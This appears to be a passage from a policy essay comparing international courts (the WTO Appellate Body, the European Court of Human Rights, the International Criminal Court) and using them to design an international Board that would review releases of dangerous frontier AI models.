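But a national legislature can usually correct a national court. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at an American tyre factory, sued because her employer had paid her less than men in the same job. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that she had complained too late. Less than two years later, Congress changed the law so that each unequal pay cheque restarts the time limit. Britain's Parliament could likewise take back the control over interest rates that it gave the Bank of England in 1998. The European Central Bank's independence is much harder to remove, because it rests on treaties that can be changed only if every EU member agrees.

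Moravcsik regards the EU's unanimity rule for treaty changes as protection against a runaway bureaucracy, and it does restrain officials who want new powers. But it also protects judges' unexpected readings of a treaty, because any government that likes a reading can veto a treaty change that would correct it.

A small change can fail even when no one has a complaint about a court. Members of the World Trade Organization had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on downloads and streaming. The agreement lapsed in March 2026 because Brazil and Turkey blocked a longer extension, according to CER's *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (2026).

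Moravcsik's reply therefore justifies the Board's independence in individual cases better than its power to develop the law. The closest national comparison is a constitutional court, whose rulings are also hard to reverse, but a country's voters can amend their constitution without the consent of twenty-nine other countries.

### How the Appellate Body worked

The WTO's Appellate Body is the clearest case of a government disabling an international court over these complaints. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The WTO's founders removed that veto by making a panel's ruling binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

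Governments worried that a bad ruling could now pass automatically, so they added an appeal. The Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each case. They could review only questions of law, had to finish within 90 days, and could not add to WTO members' duties or reduce their rights.

WTO members appointed these judges by consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. A ruling, however, took effect unless every member objected.

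### The American charges

The Office of the US Trade Representative argues American trade cases. Its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) objected that nobody had authorised "three individuals sitting in Geneva" to impose on the United States rules that Congress had never approved.

Several of USTR's charges concerned procedure. From 2011 the Appellate Body routinely missed its 90-day limit, and some appeals took more than a year. WTO rulings apply only to the future, so a country that loses can keep an illegal duty in place during the appeal. Judges also finished cases after their terms had ended, sometimes more than a year later. USTR saw a conflict of interest, because these judges collected fees only until the case ended.

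USTR also accused the judges of taking on work that belonged to others by reviewing panels' findings of fact and answering questions that they did not need to answer to settle the dispute. The judges told panels to follow earlier Appellate Body rulings unless there were "cogent reasons" not to, although that phrase appears in no WTO agreement. A country could therefore be bound by a ruling in a case it had taken no part in.

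The most disputed charge was that the judges invented rules. One example concerns dumping, or selling goods abroad for less than at home. Suppose a steelmaker charges $100 at home, and sells one shipment abroad for $90 and another for $110. The average is $100, so there seems to be no dumping. American officials would have counted the second shipment as a difference of zero instead of minus $10, and so found $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, which would justify a 5% duty. The Appellate Body ruled against this method, known as zeroing. USTR replied that the WTO's agreement on dumping doesn't forbid it.

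By USTR's count, other members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of all WTO disputes. USTR cited analyses in which up to about 90% of the cases that other countries pursued ended in a finding against the United States.

### The defence

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and the United States has also won most of the cases it brought. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), written the day after the report came out, called the report "sophomoric" and argued that the US government was itself the chronic rule-breaker.

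The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* records a milder defence from judges, WTO members and some scholars. They argue that the Appellate Body had few resources, that the agreements it applied were often vague, and that interpreting a treaty always leaves some room for choice.

USTR has the better argument about the deadline, because under the text an appeal may "in no case" take longer than 90 days. A heavy workload is a reason for governments to change that limit, but not for judges to ignore it. The defence is stronger on zeroing. If the agreement doesn't mention a method, judges who refuse to fill the gap in effect allow it, and the steelmaker pays the resulting duty.

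Jennifer Hillman, an American who served on the Appellate Body, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of the WTO's courts had helped unbalance the organisation. Governments could rarely agree on new rules, so they asked judges to decide disputes they might otherwise have settled by negotiation. The governments' failure to legislate may therefore have caused some of the overreach.

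### How one government closed the court

The United States first put pressure on individual judges. In 2011 it declined to support Hillman for a second term. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing rulings in which he had taken part. From 2017 it refused to let the selection of any new members begin.

David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a compromise in 2019 that would have restated the 90-day limit and made clear that earlier rulings were not binding precedents. The United States rejected it, arguing that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules.

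The terms of two members of the WTO Appellate Body expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member in office. An appeal needs three members, so the body could hear no new cases, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) explains. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

WTO panels still hear disputes, but a country that loses can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The panel's ruling can't become binding until the appeal ends, so the appeal blocks it indefinitely. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. In November 2022, for example, a panel ruled that Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore was illegal. Indonesia appealed the following month and kept the ban.

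The head of the WTO's legal division said there had been 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). He added that many countries choose not to appeal so that rulings can take effect. Governments also keep bringing cases. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reported 55 new disputes since the paralysis began. On 24 November, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

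So the system has not collapsed, but a losing country now decides for itself whether a ruling binds it. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records the EU's complaint that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding, independent decision with a right of appeal.

### The substitute among willing members

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that the arrangement now includes 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade. Each appeal goes to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. In December 2022 they decided their first case, over Colombian duties on frozen chips from three European countries, within 90 days.

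IDOS's *After Yaoundé* describes the arrangement as a way around a system that one member had permanently blocked. The arrangement does not help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. A similar arrangement for AI could continue among middle powers if the United States disabled the main Board, but it would not cover most of the leading developers.

In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of judges for the WTO's Appellate Body for the 100th time, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026). Colombia had proposed the selection earlier in the year on behalf of 130 members, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports. In March the members' conference had reduced the subject of reform to a "footnote", in the words of Seun in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. In May the new chair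 of the WTO's dispute settlement meetings, a Brazilian ambassador, said he intended to restart talks on reform. The United States refused for the 97th time that same day, by the count in *WTO* (Kanth, 2026).

The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid part of this problem. If governments chose the Board's members by a two-thirds vote, no single government could leave the seats empty. The treaty could also let a ruling stand when nobody can hear the appeal. However, the United States might not have joined the WTO's court on those terms, or might have left. Moravcsik points out that insulated institutions last only while powerful members would rather stay than leave. The consensus rule let the United States stay in the WTO while escaping its judges. That hurt the court but may have been better for the rest of the organisation.

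### Prisoners' votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has faced similar complaints for longer and still operates. Its judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which now covers 46 countries. Since 1978 they have described the Convention as a living instrument that they interpret in light of present-day conditions. They first used the phrase when they ruled that birching a fifteen-year-old, as a court on the Isle of Man had ordered, was a degrading punishment.

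British law barred all convicted prisoners from voting. John Hirst, serving a sentence for manslaughter, challenged the ban. The European Convention on Human Rights requires free elections but doesn't mention prisoners, or even state that each person has a right to vote. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to five that a ban on every prisoner, whatever the crime or sentence, went too far. The majority also found no sign that Parliament had ever weighed the arguments. The five judges in the minority dissented, warning that the Court was not a legislator.

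In February 2011 the House of Commons debated the issue and voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. That met the majority's criticism that Parliament hadn't considered the matter, but it did not change the ruling. The dispute lasted until 2018, when the other governments accepted a small concession from Britain to let prisoners vote while on temporary release, which affected perhaps a hundred people at a time.

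Britain also tried to change the Court. In April 2012 it hosted a conference in Brighton, where all the member governments agreed on a declaration asking for more emphasis on the principle that national authorities protect rights first, and on the "margin of appreciation", the room for choice that the judges leave to each country. A month later the Court upheld an Italian voting ban that applied only to people given longer prison sentences.

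Protocol 15 put both ideas into the Convention's preamble and cut the time limit for bringing a case from six months to four. Every member had to ratify it, and although no government strongly opposed it, it did not come into force until August 2021, more than nine years after Brighton.

### The 2025 letter on migration

On 22 May 2025 the leaders of Denmark, Italy, Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published a letter arguing that the European Court of Human Rights had stretched the European Convention on Human Rights too far in some migration cases. They wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit crimes. Alain Berset, who heads the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, replied that courts should not face political pressure.

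By December, 27 of the 46 governments had signed a similar statement. All 46 agreed to prepare a political declaration on migration for their ministers' meeting in Chișinău in May 2026. Such a declaration doesn't amend the Convention, so the judges decide how much weight to give it.

This dispute has gone better for the Court than the American one did for the Appellate Body, partly because no government can leave the Court without judges by itself. Each country nominates three candidates for its own seat, and a parliamentary assembly elects one by majority vote. Governments that want a different interpretation have to persuade the judges or one another. Critics can fairly object that persuasion is a weak substitute for control. Britain's elected chamber rejected a ruling by more than ten to one, and Britain still had to negotiate for another seven years.

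A campaign of this kind might improve the Board's later rulings, but it would come too late for Kestrel's model.

### The judicial trilemma

The American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that governments wanting a court that is independent and also answers to them can have only part of what they want, because three goals conflict.

Dunoff and Pollack describe a judicial trilemma, in which a court can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. A court is independent if its judges can decide cases on the facts and the law without fear of punishment. It is accountable if governments have a regular check on the judges, most often through reappointment. It is transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted, for example through signed opinions and dissents.

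If a judge wants a second term and her votes are public, her government can punish her for a vote it dislikes, which makes her less independent. She is safer if the court hides individual votes, but then outsiders can't see how each judge voted. If she serves a single term, the court can safely publish her votes, but governments lose their main check on her.

| Court | Term of office | Are individual votes public? | Which goal suffers most? |
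|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | No, separate opinions were anonymous | Transparency |

The Appellate Body's experience suggests that secrecy protects judges only weakly. Its opinions did not name their authors, but the three members who heard each case were publicly known. The United States held Chang responsible for his panels' rulings without needing to know how he had voted.

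Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, responded that independence should come first. Her view is understandable, since she lost her seat when her own government withdrew its support. Gleider Hernández finds the theory too American, as de Búrca (2017) reports in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*. He would add a fourth goal, the authority of the court as a whole, which a stream of individual opinions might weaken. Eric Posner and John Yoo, two American law professors, dispute that states benefit from independent judges.

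*Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* (2017) raises the possibility that shorter terms make judges more independent. A government might try to force a judge out if it would otherwise have to wait nine years for a vacancy, but leave her alone if it expects one soon.

### Choosing terms for the Board

The trilemma concerns secret votes, but the Board would also have secret evidence. It can't publish the prompts that get Kestrel's model to attack hospital networks, or details that would let a rival copy the model. If it also hid its members' votes, the public would learn only that nine people had reviewed undisclosed evidence and forbidden the release. The European Court of Justice is therefore a poor example for the Board to follow, although secret votes work reasonably well for a court that hears most of its evidence in the open.

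Public votes combined with renewable terms would be worse, because Kestrel's government could oppose a second term for a member who voted to forbid the release. A single term with public votes, as in Strasbourg, is therefore probably the better choice for the Board.

However, a member near the end of a nine-year term might understand current models badly after eight years away from research. A single six-year term would reduce this problem. If governments replaced three of the nine members every two years, a coalition that wanted a different approach could change the majority in two rounds, which would take two to four years. Governments would keep some influence over the Board's general direction but could not change the result on Kestrel. Frequent vacancies would also give them less reason to force anyone out.

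A member who can't be reappointed still needs another job. She might go easy on a developer that could hire her, so the treaty should ban members from working for developers for a few years after their terms end and pay them during that time.

The treaty also has to cover periods when governments are late in choosing a successor. The statute of the International Court of Justice requires judges to stay in office until they are replaced. The Appellate Body had only its own rule letting members finish their cases after their terms ended, and that rule became one of the United States' complaints against it.

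Published dissents would be especially useful when evidence is secret. Suppose the Board votes six to three against Kestrel, and the three write that the testers' attacks would work only for someone already inside the hospital's network. Outsiders can't check this, but they learn that three members who saw all the evidence were not convinced, and roughly why. If the vote is unanimous, outsiders have more reason to trust the result. The majority should not decide what to redact from the dissent for security reasons, because it could remove the most embarrassing parts. A separate security officer could redact both opinions under the same rules.

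Kestrel's government could quote the three dissenting members to justify ignoring the order, much as British critics of *Hirst* could quote its five dissenters. But the Board could tolerate that more easily than the suspicion that it hides disagreement.

None of this gives the public an advocate in the secret part of the case. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists usually hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint outsiders with security clearance to argue against a request. Kestrel would attend the Board's hearings and know its own evidence, but hospitals, users and smaller developers would have no one to speak for them. A public advocate with security clearance could question both Kestrel and the Board's testers, and could appeal if the Board let a dangerous model through. This would add some accountability that doesn't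 depend on threatening anyone's job.

### How far a narrow mandate would help

Governments could also limit overreach by giving the Board very little to interpret. The treaty might allow it to stop a release only for a "dangerous capability", and define this as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or a few other listed harms.

But even a brief phrase can be disputed for years. WTO rules restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body". USTR argued that a public body is any organisation a government controls. The Appellate Body required more than control, and looked for some exercise of governmental authority. The meaning of "public body" can decide whether cheap steel from a Chinese state-owned company counts as a subsidy.

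The term "serious help" has the same weakness, because the Board must decide what to compare the model with. Suppose that in a trial, 100 people with no hacking experience try to break into a copy of a hospital network. Five succeed without AI, 20 with models already on the market, and 24 with Kestrel's model. If the Board treats an increase of ten people as serious, Kestrel's model gives serious help compared with no AI, but not compared with the models already on the market.

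| Compared with | Increase with Kestrel's model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19 people | The Board forbids the release |
| Models already on the market | 4 people | Kestrel can release |

People acting in good faith could reach either result. Anthropic used the second comparison in June 2026, when it argued that eight other models could write the same code as Fable 5. That comparison has its own danger, because each new model could add four people to the total and no model would ever cross the line.

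The drafters can settle this question by writing the comparison into the treaty, but they can't foresee every other question. A precise list also becomes outdated. If a future model could disable power stations in a way the drafters had not foreseen, a Board that read the treaty strictly would have to allow it, and one that read it broadly would be accused of inventing powers.

A narrow mandate would therefore make overreach smaller and easier to recognise, but governments would still need a practical way to correct the Board. If each of the thirty governments had an independent 90% chance of supporting a sensible correction, the chance that all thirty would agree would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 23 votes were enough, just over three-quarters, the chance of passing the correction would be above 99%. Allies vote together, so real votes would not be independent, but the gap between the two rules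 is large enough to matter.

Governments may not use a voting power even when a treaty grants it. WTO members have always been able to issue binding interpretations by a three-quarters vote, but never have, because they are used to acting by consensus. An AI treaty could automatically trigger a vote whenever the Board interpreted "dangerous capability" in a new way, giving governments 90 days to replace the interpretation with their own. Their version should apply only to later cases. Otherwise Kestrel's government could spend the 90 days collecting votes to lift the restrictions on Kestrel's model, and the Board would lose its independence in the pending case, where it matters most.

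## The objections that international courts are biased or ineffective

A Board that kept strictly to its mandate could still be harder on some countries' companies than on others, or give orders that changed very little. Critics make both complaints about existing international courts. The accusation of bias has done the most damage to the International Criminal Court (ICC). Several African governments say it prosecutes only people from weak countries, while the United States objects that it pursues Americans and Israelis, whose countries never accepted its authority.

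### Whom the International Criminal Court prosecutes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in The Hague in 2002 and has 125 member states. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, but only if no country with jurisdiction has made a genuine attempt to deal with the crime. The suspect must normally be a citizen of a member state or have committed the crime on a member's territory. The UN Security Council can also refer situations in other countries to the court.

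Until January 2016, every full investigation by the International Criminal Court was in Africa, and until 2022 everyone the Court had publicly charged was African. The African Union protested when the prosecutor pursued Omar al-Bashir of Sudan and Uhuru Kenyatta of Kenya. In 2017 the Union adopted a non-binding strategy for its members to leave the Court together, but they did not carry it out.

The number of African situations before the International Criminal Court is weak evidence of bias on its own. Of the nine the Court had taken up by 2015, the countries' own governments had referred five: Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali, and the Central African Republic twice. The Security Council had referred Libya and the Darfur region of Sudan. The prosecutor had chosen only Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, and Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2015 the criminologists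 Alette Smeulers, Maartje Weerdesteijn and Barbora Hola compared the prosecutor's choices with measures of how serious the crimes were in places where the Court had jurisdiction. They concluded that the prosecutor had mostly picked the gravest situations available.

But the way cases reach the Court protects some suspects. A government that invites the prosecutor in usually wants action against its enemies. In Uganda, the Court's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, charged commanders of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, but no government soldiers. Permanent members of the Security Council can veto referrals to shield themselves and their allies, as Russia and China did for Syria in 2014. Even an impartial prosecutor would therefore bring more cases against the weak.

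A prosecutor may also avoid strong opponents. In 2021 the Court's prosecutor set aside alleged crimes by American forces in Afghanistan to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. More recently the Court has issued arrest warrants for leaders of stronger states, including Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023 and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. These warrants weaken the accusation that it prosecutes only Africans, but they have given it much more powerful enemies.

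### Governments that leave

Some governments that complain of bias also have reasons to fear the International Criminal Court. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger called the Court "a tool of neocolonial repression", according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that their formal notices of withdrawal did not mention the growing condemnation of atrocities by their own forces.

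Yet the Court is not publicly investigating Burkina Faso or Niger, as Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger* (2026) notes, so escaping a known case cannot be their only motive. Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026) reports that Venezuela, where the Court is investigating, announced in July that it would leave because the Court was "geographically biased".

| Country | Notice of withdrawal | Position in late 2026 |
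|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Cancelled its withdrawal in May 2026 |
| Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali | June 2026 | Members until June 2027 |
| Venezuela and Chad | Announced plans to leave by August 2026 | Still members, because leaving takes a year |

Withdrawing from the International Criminal Court does not cancel the duties a state had while it was a member, but suspects reach The Hague only if somebody arrests them. The Philippines left while the prosecutor was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. In March 2025, with a political rival in power, police in Manila arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. Burundi left two days after the judges authorised an investigation there, and no Burundian official has stood trial.

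Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced his country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) during a visit by Netanyahu, whom Hungary was supposed to arrest. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, cancelled the withdrawal shortly before it would have taken effect on 2 June 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*).

### The American objection

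The United States objects that the Court claims authority over citizens of countries that never joined. The Court does so when the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. Palestine joined in 2015, so the Court considers that it may try Israelis for crimes in Gaza.

Supporters of this rule argue that any country may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, and may therefore ask an international court to do it instead. The American legal scholar Madeline Morris replied in 2001 that the crimes in such cases are often not ordinary ones. If a soldier was carrying out his government's policy, the court must decide whether that policy was lawful, and is in effect judging a state that never accepted its authority.

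The Board would run into the same objection if it tried to stop Kestrel's rival, whose home state is outside the treaty. It could defend a ban on selling the rival's model in the thirty member states, because each state may regulate its own market. Ordering the rival to stop training the model at home would be much harder to defend.

### Sanctions on the judges and then on the Court

President Trump authorised sanctions on people connected with the Court in February 2025. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of its 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors and the former chief prosecutor, according to the Associated Press article *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). The sanctions freeze the officials' assets in the United States and bar them and their families from entering the country. One judge, Kimberly Prost of Canada, lost the use of her credit cards,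 and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two judges three days after they had voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal, and that he cited those votes. The Board's members could face similar pressure. Most ICC judges serve a single nine-year term and their votes are public, much like the arrangement that seemed best for the Board. A single term protects a judge from pressure by governments that might reappoint her, but a foreign government can still close her bank account.

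On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court as a whole. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to a Reuters report in Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that even a foreign bank could lose access to the American banking system if it keeps serving the Court. The Court could therefore lose its suppliers of banking, software and travel even in countries that support it.

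The US Treasury issued temporary licences for some transactions, including telecommunications, software and pensions. JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) reports that the licences last 180 days, which in effect gives the Court until April 2027 to satisfy American demands. The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, replied that it would keep acting only on the law and the evidence. Eight governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, issued a statement supporting the Court. It had already begun moving some office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives. In late November, nobody could know how well the Court would work once the licences expired.

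The sanctions are good evidence that a court can have legally independent judges and still depend on a hostile state for its daily work. They do not indicate that the Court is biased, since a government would also dislike an accurate ruling against its own officials.

### The argument for dependent tribunals

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) predicted that the International Criminal Court would be ineffective because of its independence. They argue that an arbitrator whom two states choose together wants both to hire him again, so he looks for a ruling that each prefers to continuing the dispute. A judge who serves a fixed term on a permanent court doesn't need either state's approval. She may favour her own ideals or the interests of states outside the dispute, and the losing state may then ignore her ruling.

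Some critics argue that independent judges work well inside a country because the government enforces their judgments and the legislature can correct their mistakes. An international court has neither form of support, so these critics think it should stay close to what the parties want.

To test the idea, they gave each tribunal up to five points for independence. It gets a point if:

- a state can face a case without agreeing to that particular case
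- a panel may hear the case without a judge from the state's own country
- the tribunal is permanent
- its judges serve terms that outlast a single dispute
- other states may join the case.

They then looked at how often states obeyed each tribunal, how often they used it, and whether the treaty behind it achieved more.

| Tribunal | Independence score | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One-off arbitration | 0 | 44–94% |
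| GATT, the trade system before the WTO | 0 | 38% |
| International Court of Justice, with consent to the case or through a treaty | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| International Court of Justice, with general consent in advance | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

The range for arbitration is wide because the compliance records are incomplete. Of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989, Posner and Yoo had information on compliance for 220, and the loser obeyed in 206 of these, or 94%. If the loser disobeyed in all 247 remaining cases, the rate would be 44%. The trade figures include settlements as well as rulings.

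Three of the four most independent tribunals in the table have high compliance, which appears to contradict the theory. Posner and Yoo exclude the two European courts because, they say, EU members are more like Illinois and Indiana than like Indonesia and Peru. They argue that European states were already uniting politically, and that this unity made independent courts possible.

The International Court of Justice provides better evidence for the critics, because its authority to hear a case can arise in different ways. When both states agreed to send a particular dispute to the Court, the loser complied in 12 of 14 cases. When the Court's authority came from an earlier treaty, the loser complied in 9 of 15. When both states had accepted the Court's authority in advance for disputes in general, the loser complied in 4 of 10.

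The most famous refusal came in one of these last cases. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its ports and backing armed rebels. Three days earlier, the US government had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its consent, although it had promised six months' notice of any such change. The Court decided to hear the case anyway, and in 1985 the United States withdrew its general consent. The Court ruled against it in 1986, and the United States ignored the ruling.

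For trade, Posner and Yoo compared the WTO with GATT, under which a losing country could veto a ruling. The WTO removed that veto. After a clear ruling against them, defendants complied fully in 73% of 41 WTO cases and 54% of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994, a difference that Posner and Yoo report was not statistically significant. After adjusting for growing membership, they also found that countries used the two systems at similar rates. They cite the economist Chad Bown, who found that a complaint was more likely to increase trade when the complaining country could retaliate strongly, but that it made no clear difference whether the complaint was brought under GATT or the WTO.

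### Helfer and Slaughter's reply

In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) argued that Posner and Yoo had chosen their evidence badly. The study left out at least fifteen international courts, all independent on its own scale. States also kept creating independent courts and using them more, which would be strange if these courts served them so poorly. By one count, international courts heard 18,277 cases up to 2002, 14,946 of them in the last thirteen years of that period.

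They also object to the exclusion of Europe's courts. The European Court of Human Rights then covered 45 states, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan, which did not resemble American states in one federation. The comparison between GATT and the WTO also depends on the years chosen. Over the whole GATT period, from 1948 to 1994, defendants complied fully in only 42% of the cases they lost.

One of Posner and Yoo's best examples is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Each government chose three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, and compliance with its awards was almost complete. Helfer and Slaughter reply that a bank already held Iranian money to pay the awards, so high compliance was almost certain however the governments chose the judges.

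The compliance count for the International Court of Justice is also uncertain, because scholars who read the same judgments can disagree about whether a state has done enough. Helfer and Slaughter cite a study by Colter Paulson of final judgments in fourteen cases filed since 1987. He found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in the other five, and no link between compliance and whether the parties had agreed to send the case to the Court.

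Under their own theory of "constrained independence", governments give judges secure terms to make their promises to one another more believable. They then limit the judges in less direct ways, for example by drafting precise rules, excluding some subjects, or telling the court how much to defer to national officials. Judges also want other judges and lawyers to respect their reasoning. These limits are deliberately awkward to use, so they restrain a court over time without letting a government dictate a ruling.

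Helfer and Slaughter accept that dependent tribunals can work well for disputes between two countries, which can retaliate against each other anyway. But if two states quarrel over a stock of migrating fish, an arbitrator who wants to please both may let each catch more, even though many other states depend on the stock. An AI arbitrator chosen by Kestrel's government and one other could similarly approve a compromise that suited both but ignored hospitals in the remaining states.

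### What the figures can support

Posner and Yoo claim that nobody has shown that independence helps, and also that it does harm. Their data support the first claim better than the second. The 40% rate for the International Court of Justice rests on ten cases, so if two had turned out differently, it would have been 60%, the same as for cases under a treaty. The difference in the trade cases is not statistically significant, but with about a hundred cases it might still be real.

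Selection is a bigger problem. Countries may agree to send the Court only the disputes they are willing to lose, such as a quarrel over a small stretch of border, while a government that is sued has no such choice. High compliance in cases submitted by agreement might then reflect low stakes rather than judges' eagerness to please the parties. Posner and Yoo acknowledge this problem. It also affects Helfer and Slaughter's argument, because governments that already mean to cooperate may be the ones that create independent courts.

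Posner and Yoo's predictions about the ICC have proved partly right. They expected only states without significant military operations abroad to remain members, but Britain and France have stayed. They also expected most members to fail to hand over suspects, and Hungary's welcome of Netanyahu fits that prediction. They thought a suspect would appear mainly when a new government gained from surrendering him. Duterte's arrest nearly fits, though the Philippines had not lost a war.

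### Why a court can be obeyed and still change little

Compliance means doing what a ruling orders, while effectiveness means that the court changes behavior. A driver who goes at 40 on a road with a limit of 100 is complying, but the limit has no effect on his speed.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) mostly accepted other scholars' finding that states usually keep their treaties even with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that states often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, and that such treaties need no enforcement. A treaty that demanded a large sacrifice might need a great deal of enforcement.

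Suppose a court rules against governments in 100 cases and they obey in 90. If they would have acted the same way without the court in 80 of those 90, the court has changed their conduct in only 10. A court that hears tougher cases may change conduct in many more of them, even if governments obey it less often.

| | Rulings | Obeyed | Would have happened anyway | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
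| Court with easy cases | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Court with hard cases | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A compliance rate also leaves out disputes that end before a ruling. If a court is so credible that 80 of 100 governments back down as soon as somebody sues them, only the 20 most stubborn reach judgment. If 10 of those 20 comply, the compliance rate is 50%, although the court has changed conduct in 90 cases.

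Recent figures on compliance with the European Court of Human Rights depend heavily on what is counted. Two groups that press for implementation, Democracy Reporting International and the European Implementation Network, found in 2024 that EU countries had yet to fully implement about 44% of the leading judgments against them from the ten years before the start of that year. Leading judgments reveal a new problem in a country's law or practice, so the country must usually change a rule and not just pay the winner.

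This is far worse than the 80% compliance in Posner and Yoo's table, but they concede they do not really know whether compliance with that court is high. The newer count has its own bias, because a judgment from last year counts as unfinished even if the government is already changing the law. It is probably a better guide to whether governments make expensive, general reforms than to how often they pay compensation.

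To measure effectiveness, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance as the main exceptions. Enforcement was the only design choice they found that might improve results. However, they studied treaties rather than court rulings, and governments may put strong enforcement into treaties they already intend to keep. Still, the finding fits Downs and colleagues' warning that easy compliance with weak treaties is weak evidence that states will comply with demanding ones.

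A court's ruling can also affect countries that were not part of the case. Helfer and the political scientist Erik Voeten found in 2014 that European rulings on the rights of gay and transgender people made reform more likely in other member states. A compliance rate that counts only the losing country would miss this effect.

The Board's effect is the difference between what companies do after its orders and what they would have done under national regulation alone. If it forbids ten releases and every company obeys, but national regulators would have stopped eight of them anyway, the Board has prevented only two. Preventing those two could still justify its cost if one of the models would have helped attackers shut down hospitals.

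### Whether an AI body would be biased

The Board would attract charges of bias even if its members were fair, because most frontier models come from two countries. Suppose it reviews 40 American models and 10 Chinese ones, and blocks eight American and two Chinese. It would have blocked 20% of each country's models, but American critics could still point out that 80% of the blocked models were American. Outsiders would need to compare decisions on models with similar test results to detect bias, so the Board should publish as much about the models it approves as about those it blocks.

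A size threshold for review would prevent some of the ICC's selection problems, because the Board would not choose its cases. The threshold would not help with models that a government hid or with companies outside the treaty. Companies that report honestly could face more orders than those that don't.

Relying on experts could bias the Board in the other direction, because many experts have worked for a leading developer or hope to. Any limits on the members' later jobs should therefore also apply to the testers who advise them.

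Computing power is an even more obvious weakness. If the testers rent their computers from an American cloud company, an American sanctions order could stop their work within hours, much as British testers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. The testers could move their office work to open-source software fairly easily, but they would struggle to replace thousands of advanced chips, especially when the state imposing the sanctions controls their export.

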